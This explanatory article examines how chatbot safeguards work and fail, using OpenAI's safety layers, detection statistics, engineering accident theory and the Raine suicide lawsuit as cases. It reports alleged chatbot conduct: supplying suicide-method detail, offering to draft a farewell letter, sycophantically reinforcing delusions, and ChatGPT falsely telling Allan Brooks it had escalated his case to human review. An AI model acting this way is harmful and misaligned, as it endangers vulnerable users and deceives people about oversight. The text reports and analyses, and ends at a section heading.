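# Causes of harm from conversational AI, and whether safety filters prevent it

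## How chatbot safeguards work and what it means for one to fail

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible next word. Their makers then train them further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. People use chatbots for homework and computer code, and also for company, advice and comfort. Since 2023, relatives, doctors, lawyers and journalists have linked chatbots to suicides, killings, delusions and deaths after bad advice on medicines or drugs. Many of these links are allegations. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cite several cases in which families and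 survivors allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

When harm is linked to a chatbot, there are three possible explanations. The safeguards may have failed, where a safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from contributing to harm, from model training to human review. The safeguards may have worked as designed, meaning that the product behaved as the developer's rules specify, but the harm happened anyway. Or the chatbot may not have been the decisive cause, which is a claim about the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the chatbot had been absent or had behaved differently. Choosing among these explanations requires the chat log, which is the stored record of what the user and the chatbot wrote, and an understanding of what the systems behind the chat window were meant to do.

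### One message, from the keyboard to the reviewer

Suppose a woman writes to ChatGPT, "I lost my job in March. I don't think anyone would notice if I wasn't around." ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI has publicly described each layer of its safeguards.

The first safeguard is the trained refusal, a habit the model learns in training of declining or redirecting certain requests. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. Its Model Spec, a public rulebook, sets out which habits the company wants. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can switch that rule off. The rule also applies when someone only hints at suicide or makes an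 ambiguous remark alongside worrying details, so it covers the woman's message.

Models do not always follow their written rules, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training lags behind revisions to the rules, sometimes produces the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to a new case. It also has little information beyond the current conversation. Clinicians' best predictors of suicide risk are past suicide attempts and self-injury, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to that history.

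Safety filters run alongside the model. They are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A filter scores messages for dangerous content and can trigger a block, a warning or a review when the score passes a threshold that someone has set. It may read the user's message, the model's reply before it is sent, or both. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers flag as contrary to the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison of products as of February 2026, Anthropic's classifier brings up a crisis banner, Google's Gemini redirects users to crisis information and ends the exchange, and Meta supplies a filter that outside developers can turn on or leave off.

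A filter can stop a bad reply after the model has composed it, which training cannot do. But it depends on a classifier scoring the content accurately. OpenAI conceded that some content had slipped through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. The amount of text the filter checks also matters. "I don't think anyone would notice" looks mild by itself and less mild after fifty messages of despair. All the companies in the primer's comparison filter at least single messages, but patterns across a long conversation, or across several, are harder to catch. OpenAI also admits that the model itself has a long-conversation decline, meaning that it gives more unsafe replies as a conversation or a series of conversations grows longer.

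If the system recognises the danger, the woman should receive a crisis referral, a reply or banner that points her to a hotline, emergency services or a trusted person. ChatGPT gives the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says it now also shows localized helplines through a partner, ThroughLine. Some laws now require referrals. They are easy to provide to every user the system recognises as at risk, but a person given a phone number must then seek help on their own. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan in the clinical sense, which is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact that patient and clinician draw up together.

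Detection can also change which model answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply and which OpenAI says apply safety guidelines more consistently. A month later, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) described sending users of its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead, for speed. Both approaches depend on detection, so an unflagged message stays with the model the user picked.

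If the writer had been fifteen, other settings would apply. In late 2025, OpenAI was introducing a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. When the estimate is uncertain, the account defaults to the teen version, which reduces graphic content and romantic or violent role-play. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive an alert when the system and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. But the teenager must consent to the link, parents ordinarily cannot read the conversations, and no age check is reliable yet.

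The last safeguard is escalation, which means passing a conversation to a human reviewer, a parent, a chosen contact or the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure for violence. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff read it in context and decide whether to dismiss it, act on it or investigate further. They can ban the account and look for the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police, even if the user never specified a target, means and time. Reviewers can consider irony, fiction and context, which an automated score cannot, but they see only the cases that the automated systems flag, and banning users does not change what they intend to do.

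Fewer escalation steps exist for people who are a danger only to themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did so, or that connected such users directly with a human helper. That April, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive a notification. Without such a contact, even when every layer of safeguards works, the woman who wrote at two in the morning gets a kind reply and a number to call, and nobody who knows her is notified.

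### How many people the safeguards have to find

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). With roughly 800 million weekly users, those percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The two groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some users twice.

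To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are desirable, and then estimated how much of its live traffic fits them. This is difficult because such conversations are rare. By the same estimates, about one message in 2,000 contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and about one in 10,000 contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector for something so rare has to trade off recall, the share of dangerous conversations it flags, against precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

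In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 150 are at risk. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 999 by mistake, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 12%. Counting the flags would put the at-risk rate at 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also find fewer of the people at risk.

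OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off, but its post does not give its detector's precision or recall, so an outsider cannot tell whether 1.2 million is too high or too low, or by how much. The company called the numbers its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. The figures also count signs in text rather than diagnoses, and they do not measure how many of these people came to harm or whether ChatGPT made their week better or worse.

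### Four meanings of "failure"

When a family says that the safeguards failed, any of four things may have happened.

A missed detection is a dangerous message or reply that a safeguard was meant to catch but did not. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has given his dog to his sister, paid the rent through June and feels lighter than he has in years, and the chatbot congratulates him on getting organised and offers a packing list. This is a missed detection because, under its rules, the model is supposed to pay attention to possible indirect signs of suicide risk. A detection is also missed when a filter scores a dangerous message too low.

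A safeguard can also fail when the system detects the danger but nothing is done about it. For example, a student writes that she has decided to end her life at the weekend. The filter's score is well over the threshold and a flag goes into a queue, but no banner appears, nobody opens the queue, and the chatbot's next reply is "Shall we go back to your cover letter?" The chat log would look the same if the filter had missed the message. Only the company's internal records of scores, flags and reviewers' decisions can show which failure occurred. The difference affects the remedy, because a better filter won't help if nobody reads its flags.

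Sometimes a chatbot gives the planned response and it does not help. A veteran writes that he wants to die, and the chatbot answers with sympathy and the 988 number. "I called them once and the police turned up," he writes. "Never again." The next reply is just as sympathetic and repeats the number. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crisis avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. The chatbot followed its rules, which called for a referral. Whether a better reply existed is a clinical question, and clinicians disagree on such questions. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had chosen by coin toss.

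The remaining possibility is that no safeguard was written to cover the conversation. For example, a user might write, "Third night with no sleep and my head has never been clearer. I'm driving to the coast and back before work." The chatbot replies with praise for his energy and a question about his route. He has not mentioned suicide, threatened anyone or asked for forbidden information. OpenAI described a very similar case in August 2025 and acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the idea, because the company's first measures had focused on acute self-harm.

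By late October the Model Spec contained an explicit rule against encouraging delusions or mania, so the same exchange in November would be a missed detection. OpenAI presents the rule as a longstanding goal made more explicit, which means the August exchange could arguably count as one too. Classifying an incident therefore requires knowing its date and the rules in force on that date. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", but it also writes the target up to three months ahead of what its models actually do, so a departure from the rules may be either a defect or unfinished work.

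### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers faced this ambiguity well before chatbots. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents, in which a part does not do its job, from system accidents, which arise from how parts interact. System accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

Her example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all its settings unchanged and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When a signal came in that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did just that. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated,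 the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the air. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the parts were already working as designed.

Leveson's later book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines a component failure as a component not performing its intended function, as set out in its written requirements. Reliability is the probability that the component meets those requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it is a property of the whole system. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop the car in so short a distance. By these definitions, the packing list and the unread flag are component failures, but the veteran's second referral is not. Neither is the sleepless driver's cheerful reply, if no rule covered it.

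A chatbot can follow a safety rule and still respond inadequately, because whoever writes the rule has to choose in advance which signs will trigger it. Two examples in OpenAI's Model Spec show the problem. In the first, a user remarks that television newscasters can read his thoughts and shows no distress. The recommended answer calls this interesting, grants that he seems to have noticed a strong link, mentions coincidence and invites him to think of times when the link did not hold. In the second, the user adds that it is beginning to stress him out, and the same answer is now rated as having "minor issues" because it fails to respond to his distress. The reply's rating therefore depends on whether the user mentions being upset. But some people with delusions are delighted by them rather than frightened, and a chatbot that follows the rules will give them the milder reply.

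Interactions between layers can cause a failure, as they did in the reactor. For example, a chatbot might have a memory feature that carries details from one night's chat to the next, a model that has learned to affirm feelings, and a filter tuned to explicit talk of self-harm. The model might also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user whatever the merits. Someone with a budding false belief would then get warm replies that resume where last night's ended, without raising the filter's score. The result could be a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief. Sycophancy goes against OpenAI's rules, but the amount in each reply may be too slight for anyone to call a violation. Saltz and Leibowicz list memory among the known hazards because it can sustain a delusion from one conversation to the next.

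The distinction also affects how to interpret a company's test results. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with its taxonomies, up from 27% for the previous version. That is a large gain in reliability, but the conversations were chosen for their difficulty, so the remaining 8% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The scores measure how well the replies met a specification, not how users fared.

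The analogy with engineering has limits. Someone could check the reactor's software against its requirement, but a language model's requirements are prose and examples, and two careful readers may disagree on whether a reply complied. The user, unlike a component, has no specification. One part of the engineering argument does apply to the companies. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) observes that most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety, and that employees who each do their jobs reliably can compromise safety while serving that purpose. A product team that wants people to enjoy a conversation and keep it going is in that position.

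Leveson also warns against looking for a single cause. In 1995 a pilot approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed R into the flight computer when he needed to type ROZO, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. She lists seven explanations, including the crew's haste, the airline's training, a chart that disagreed with the computer's database and the lack of an international standard for such databases. Each fully accounts for the turn. She argues that investigators who want somebody to blame tend to stop at the first explanation that lets them do so. Investigators of a death after months of conversation with a chatbot have a similar choice of explanations, because a missed detection, an inadequate rule and an illness that began long before the first message can all be part of the same case.

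## Three explanations of the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chat logs when they searched his devices. That August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Other suits have followed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court combined a number of ChatGPT cases in California into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints from eight state attorneys general in one week of October.

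In the Raine case both sides argue from the same chat log, and between them they put forward all three explanations.

### What the two sides agree on, and what they allege

The family's account comes mainly from the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, prepared in October 2025. A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, so its contents are allegations. OpenAI filed its answer in November.

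In both accounts, Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide and told it that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven, and ChatGPT sometimes pointed him towards help. The sides differ slightly on how long he used it. The Raines' lawyers date his regular use from September 2024, which makes seven months, while OpenAI counts roughly nine, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Occasional use before that September might account for the difference.

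Edelson PC counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and stresses that the chatbot raised the subject six times as often as he did. That ratio is hard to interpret because ChatGPT's replies tend to be much longer than the messages they answer, and a referral to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline would presumably count as a mention too.

The most serious allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote. According to Edelson PC, it was giving Adam detailed information on suicide methods by January 2025. The lawyers say he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April, and told ChatGPT about each attempt. After one of them, it advised him on hiding an injury. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, it wrote back asking him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw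 him. In the last days of his life, it offered to help him write a farewell letter.

OpenAI instead emphasises the number of referrals, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Raines' lawyers accept that some referrals occurred but call them perfunctory. They say that ChatGPT often gave none, and that when it did, it went on discussing suicide afterwards. Both sides could be right, because a hundred referrals over seven months is about one every two days, which leaves room for many dangerous exchanges without a referral.

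Outsiders cannot check these counts against the whole log because the public has only the excerpts that each side chose. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats, and said that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision.

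### Where the flag counts come from

Edelson PC states that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. It says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked this "in real-time" and never stopped a conversation. If so, OpenAI detected the danger but failed to act on it.

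The complaint offers little support for the words "in real-time". The only tool it names as the source of a score is the Moderation API, a filter that OpenAI offers to outside developers. They send it a text or an image and get back a score for each category of dangerous content. Anyone with a copy of a chat log could therefore score it months later. The lawyers cite no review queue entry, reviewer's note or other internal record from Adam's lifetime.

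They also had the numbers very early. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted the same counts from the original complaint on the day the family filed it, before the lawsuit could have obliged OpenAI to hand over any records. Most likely, someone on the family's side ran the log through the public filter after Adam's death. The complaint's discussion of whole-conversation analysis fits that reading, because the lawyers write only that such an analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs. But this is an inference, and OpenAI's systems may well have produced similar scores at the time. Some press reports left out this uncertainty. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that OpenAI's systems had found 377 messages.

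Even if the scores are retrospective, they give some idea of what a filter could have caught. Just over half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or lower. A company that acted only on scores above 90% would still have had 23 occasions to act, which is a lot for one teenager. But the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the final night, showed his preparations and scored 0%, so the same filter would have missed it.

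The lawyers compared these results with the accuracy OpenAI reported for the filter, up to 99.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. At OpenAI's estimated rate of one suicidal message in 2,000, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate on ordinary traffic.

Another set of the family's figures does not match the number of flagged messages. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint written from the family's side, puts Adam's use in April at 300 chats a day, 17% of them containing self-harm language. That is about 50 a day, or 350 a week, compared with the "over 20" flagged messages a week in the complaint. The two figures must measure different things, so quoting them together as one trend would be misleading. Perhaps one includes ChatGPT's messages, or a word search found far more than the filter did.

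### Safeguards that gave way

One explanation is that the safeguards failed. According to the family, OpenAI's rules from May 2024 onwards forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm. Giving detailed information on methods and offering to help with a farewell letter both break that rule on any reasonable reading. If the excerpts are accurate and their context does not change their meaning, ChatGPT's trained refusal failed many times.

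OpenAI also admits that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, which provides a plausible mechanism. Edelson PC adds test results from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it single questions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. If the two tests used different requests, the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone, but it does show that a perfect score on single questions didn't guarantee the same result in conversations like Adam's.

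The lawyers blame the weakness on rushed testing. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google was due to present a new model.

But the family no longer wants this to be the main explanation. Edelson PC calls OpenAI's emphasis on long conversations "a distraction" and says ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If that is true, length cannot account for everything that went wrong. The lawyers also have a tactical reason to say so, because a company's conduct looks more deliberate if it removed a safeguard than if the safeguard wore out through a technical fault. *News Alert* announces that the amended complaint changes the theory of the case from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

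### A product that did what its makers built it to do

The family's preferred explanation is that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that the death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". Edelson PC, which represents the family, says five features of GPT-4o fostered dependence: memory for personal details, a human-like manner, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour.

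The lawyers describe these features as working together. Memory was on by default, and Adam left it on. ChatGPT stored what he told it about his beliefs and tastes and used it in replies, so it seemed to know him. It affirmed what he said and invited him to say more. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March, and he told it more. After he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, but that ChatGPT had seen everything. On the lawyers' account, the damage was well under way before Adam asked for forbidden information, and a better filter for dangerous content would not have prevented most of it.

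The lawyers cite ChatGPT's copyright refusals as evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. ChatGPT declines to reproduce the text of a book, and it once refused to make Adam a picture of a famous person. These refusals show that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse requests firmly when it wanted to, but they don't show that it could make ChatGPT end a conversation. In the complaint's own example, ChatGPT refused to make the picture and then asked whether it could help with something else.

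Adam's log is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Growing distress may lead someone to spend more hours with a sympathetic chatbot, in which case the hours would be a symptom of the distress. OpenAI treats sycophancy and emotional reliance as faults to reduce. Fortune reported that, on the day of the lawsuit, the company said it had made significant progress on both with GPT-5.

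The lawyers also use "designed" loosely, to mean that the features OpenAI built and the habits it trained into the model led to these replies. That may be true even though the worst replies in the excerpts broke OpenAI's written rules. To show that OpenAI designed the replies in a stricter sense, the family needs to show that the rules themselves were at fault.

### The changes to OpenAI's rules in 2024 and 2025

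The amended complaint's main addition is the claim that OpenAI loosened its suicide rules twice before the death, both times to keep users engaged.

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines listed self-harm as inappropriate content and instructed the model to refuse requests for it with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec. It instructed the model, when users raised mental health, to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". The next version that the lawyers cite appeared on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. It kept the instruction to stay in the conversation but did not list self-harm as disallowed content. OpenAI instead covered self-harm in a section on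 risky situations, under an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

The lawyers argue that nobody could follow all of these instructions at once, because the model had to keep talking, assume the best of the user and avoid asking what he intended, while still not encouraging or enabling self-harm. They also find that ChatGPT's replies to Adam follow a pattern of acknowledging the emotion, offering reassurance and continuing the conversation. They trace each step to the February text.

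The passages the lawyers quote support part of the claim. OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and self-harm was on the 2022 list but not the February 2025 one. For the second alleged loosening, however, the lawyers reproduce only the February list, and no list from May 2024 that still included self-harm.

The 2022 rule was also narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that Edelson PC describes. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and a boy who says he finds life meaningless is not asking for any of those things. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with supportive language. If that is accurate, flat refusal had stopped being the practice more than a year before GPT-4o. Unlike the 2024 rule, the 2022 rule as quoted did not call for a crisis referral.

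Read in full, the February revision looks like a smaller change than the family's publicity suggests. *News Alert* claims that as long as death was not happening at that moment, "ChatGPT could help". But the passage on imminent harm also told the model to avoid advice that could lead to immediate physical injury, and the family concedes in its complaint that the same version said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The argument based on the alleged pattern in the replies has a similar weakness. The instructions that ask for empathy also tell the model not to normalise harmful behaviour and to suggest further support when appropriate. A reply that offers to help with a farewell letter has the tone OpenAI asked for but still breaks the rule on harmful behaviour.

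The dates are also a problem for the explanation based on the February revision. The lawyers write that Adam's use soared after 12 February, and in *News Alert* the share of chats with self-harm language rises from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. But a worsening crisis could have caused that rise without any change in the rules, and Edelson PC itself dates the first detailed information on methods to January, before the revision. OpenAI also writes its rules up to three months ahead of what its models do, so the February text may not have shaped the model Adam was using in March. The May 2024 change does not have this problem, because it came before he started using ChatGPT regularly.

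OpenAI said publicly that the excerpts needed more context and that its response to the court supplied it. In a February 2026 update, it asked readers to reserve judgment while the facts emerge in court. Neither statement discusses the rule changes. Its reported defence relies on the referrals, Adam's history and the terms of use.

It is uncertain whether the old rule would have protected him. A model that refuses to discuss suicide cannot go on to help plan one, which is a strong argument for the rule, but refusing also turns away a frightened teenager. Edelson PC cites a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended a different response. They wrote that as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should state that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and should direct them to someone they trust or to 988. This approach is firmer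 than the 2024 rule and kinder than the 2022 one.

### A boy who was already at risk

OpenAI's explanation focuses on Adam's life before and outside ChatGPT. The company told the court that a full reading of the chats shows that "his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used ChatGPT.

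Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, gives more of the company's case. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. OpenAI says he also wrote that he had raised his dose of a medication, and that it worsened his depression and made him suicidal. In its answer, OpenAI adds that he obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and at least one website.

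Together, these claims make a serious argument that Adam might have died that spring even if he had never opened ChatGPT. He had been having suicidal thoughts for about five years, was taking a drug that he believed was harming him, felt that nobody had responded to his pleas, and had other sources for whatever ChatGPT told him. Much of the evidence is in his own words, and the family's complaint confirms the longest-standing risk.

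But about five years of suicidal thoughts explain why he was vulnerable better than they explain why he died when he did. All four attempts that Edelson PC dates fall within the last three weeks of his life, after ChatGPT had begun to discuss methods with him. That sequence does not prove that ChatGPT caused them. He wrote on 10 March that he had come close many times, and his medication might have changed around the same time, so it matters a great deal when he raised the dose. The other sources he consulted weaken the claim that ChatGPT taught him something new if he found them first, but not if ChatGPT's replies led him to look for them.

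The unanswered pleas can also count against OpenAI. In one episode in the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. OpenAI could cite this as a warning that a person failed to recognise. The family's lawyers cite it because ChatGPT then agreed that the moment must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and told him that he was not invisible to it. A friend who heard the same story might have urged him to tell his mother plainly.

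OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid users to ask ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and warn them not to treat its output as their only source of truth. This may matter for deciding who is liable, but it doesn't help determine whether he would have lived without the chatbot. The rule about self-harm is also an odd one to hold against a suicidal person, because OpenAI's Model Spec provides for such users and instructs the model to let them talk. In its answer to the lawsuit, as quoted by Thubron, OpenAI calls Adam's use "unforeseeable", but it had foreseen such conversations, at least in general, because it had written instructions for them.

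### How each side combines two explanations

As with the Cali crash, several explanations can be true at once. A boy who had had suicidal thoughts for years could also have used a product that was built to affirm him and whose safeguard failed.

The Raines blame both failed safeguards and harmful design. They say that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and did nothing, and also that ChatGPT worked as its makers intended. These claims are in tension, because a product that works as intended has not broken down. Edelson PC, their law firm, reconciles them by blaming the people who wrote the rules. It argues that OpenAI's instructions were so contradictory that the safeguards were bound to fail.

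OpenAI argues that its safeguards worked as designed and that Adam was already at risk. It says that ChatGPT made referrals he did not follow, that he got around its protections, and that his troubles had begun years earlier. But Thubron reports that OpenAI also attributes the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safeguards worked. Misuse of a product can cause a death only if the product played some part in it, and a safeguard failed if a 16-year-old got around it. Defendants often plead alternatives in case one fails, so this inconsistency need not hurt OpenAI in court, but it makes the filing a poor guide to what the company thinks happened. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

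Both sides therefore say that ChatGPT did what OpenAI built it to do, but OpenAI means the referrals, and the Raines mean the warm, agreeable conversation around them.

Adam's chat log alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had been absent or behaved differently. In a September 2025 interview quoted by Edelson PC, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That number alone cannot settle the question either. With so many users, some would die after such conversations even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, or helped most of them. Deciding between the explanations requires evidence on which they predict different results.

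| Explanation | Chat logs and company records | Tests of models | Population data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards failed | Dangerous replies break the rules in force at the time. Internal records show scores that were too low, or flags that nobody acted on. | Models break their own rules in similar conversations, and better safeguards reduce the unsafe replies. | Harm falls after a company repairs its safeguards, even if people use the chatbot as much as before. |
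| The safeguards worked as designed, and harm followed | Most replies obey the rules, while the user becomes more dependent, more isolated or more certain of a false belief. | People who talk to a more agreeable or intimate version fare worse, even when no reply breaks a rule. | Harm rises with heavier use and with more agreeable versions, including among users who never get a forbidden reply. |
| The chatbot was not the decisive cause | Serious signs of danger come before the first conversation, and the user finds the same information or encouragement elsewhere. | Models may give unsafe replies, but changing those replies makes little difference to what users intend or do. | People with the same prior risk come to harm at similar rates whether or not they use a chatbot, and whichever version they use. |

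## How an incident is reconstructed

An investigation of a death linked to a chatbot often begins with a phone or a laptop. The investigator, who may be a coroner, a detective, a lawyer's expert or a reporter, tries to establish what the chatbot did, when, and under which rules. The family, the company, doctors and the police each hold part of the evidence, and the gaps in the account depend on which parts are missing.

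### The log, the memory and the settings

Investigators first need to secure the complete chat log before anyone deletes part of it. The user can access a copy through the account, and the company holds the data on its servers. A living user can hand the log over. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe during conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He later let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full conversation. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly ...* that it ran to more than a million words and 300 hours.

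After a death, relatives need a passcode or the company's cooperation to read the person's chatbot conversations, and they have to think of looking for them. One American couple learned only five months after their daughter's suicide that she had been confiding in ChatGPT.

The records the family finds may be incomplete. A screenshot leaves out earlier messages, which might include a crisis referral or a request that the chatbot play a character. A log from one chatbot also leaves out conversations with others. Brooks gave up his delusion with help from Google's Gemini, so his ChatGPT log alone might not explain why it ended.

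The investigator also needs the chatbot's memory, any standing instructions from the user and the account's age setting, as they were on the day of the incident. A stored note such as "prefers blunt answers" can shape a reply without appearing in the conversation. An investigator who hasn't seen the note could think the model is blunt by default, when the user had effectively asked for bluntness.

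### The model version and the rules in force

"ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and OpenAI changes the model behind it. Since 2025 the company has also moved some sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. An investigator therefore needs the model version for each message, and only the company is sure to have it. Without that record, the investigator may blame one model for another's dangerous reply.

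Some of the rules that applied to a reply are public. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so anyone can look up what the public rules required on a given day. Only the company has the internal training guidelines, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and its filter thresholds, so an outsider who finds no public rule against a reply can't rule out an internal one.

A written rule also doesn't show that anyone checked whether the model obeyed it. Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests for flattery and so did not know that the model was departing from its goals. If he is right, the file should also include the pre-release test results, which would show whether OpenAI saw a problem and released the model anyway, or never looked for one.

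### The company's scores and reviews

Next, the investigator needs the filter scores, the flags and the reviewers' decisions. The company holds all of them, and outsiders normally see them only through a lawsuit, a regulator or a voluntary disclosure. A score is of limited use unless the investigator also knows when the filter produced it, what threshold applied and what happened next. The investigator also needs the display records, because the text of a log may omit a crisis banner, and it could then look as though the user never saw a referral that was in fact displayed.

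The chatbot's own statements cannot fill this gap, as the end of Brooks's conversation shows. When he realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It falsely claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the session was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Landymore explains in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether an automatic flag exists. ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. When he asked, OpenAI told him it had not.

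An investigator without Adler's contacts might have quoted those lines as proof that reviewers knew about Brooks. A chat log is strong evidence of what the user read but poor evidence of what the company's systems were doing at the time.

Brooks's correspondence with the company's support staff was his one other record of what the company knew. He described the psychological harm to them in detail and enclosed excerpts from the chats. According to Adler, they replied with generic messages and advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the safety team. Such correspondence is a reason for families to search a dead relative's email as well as the chat history.

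### The timeline and the psychological autopsy

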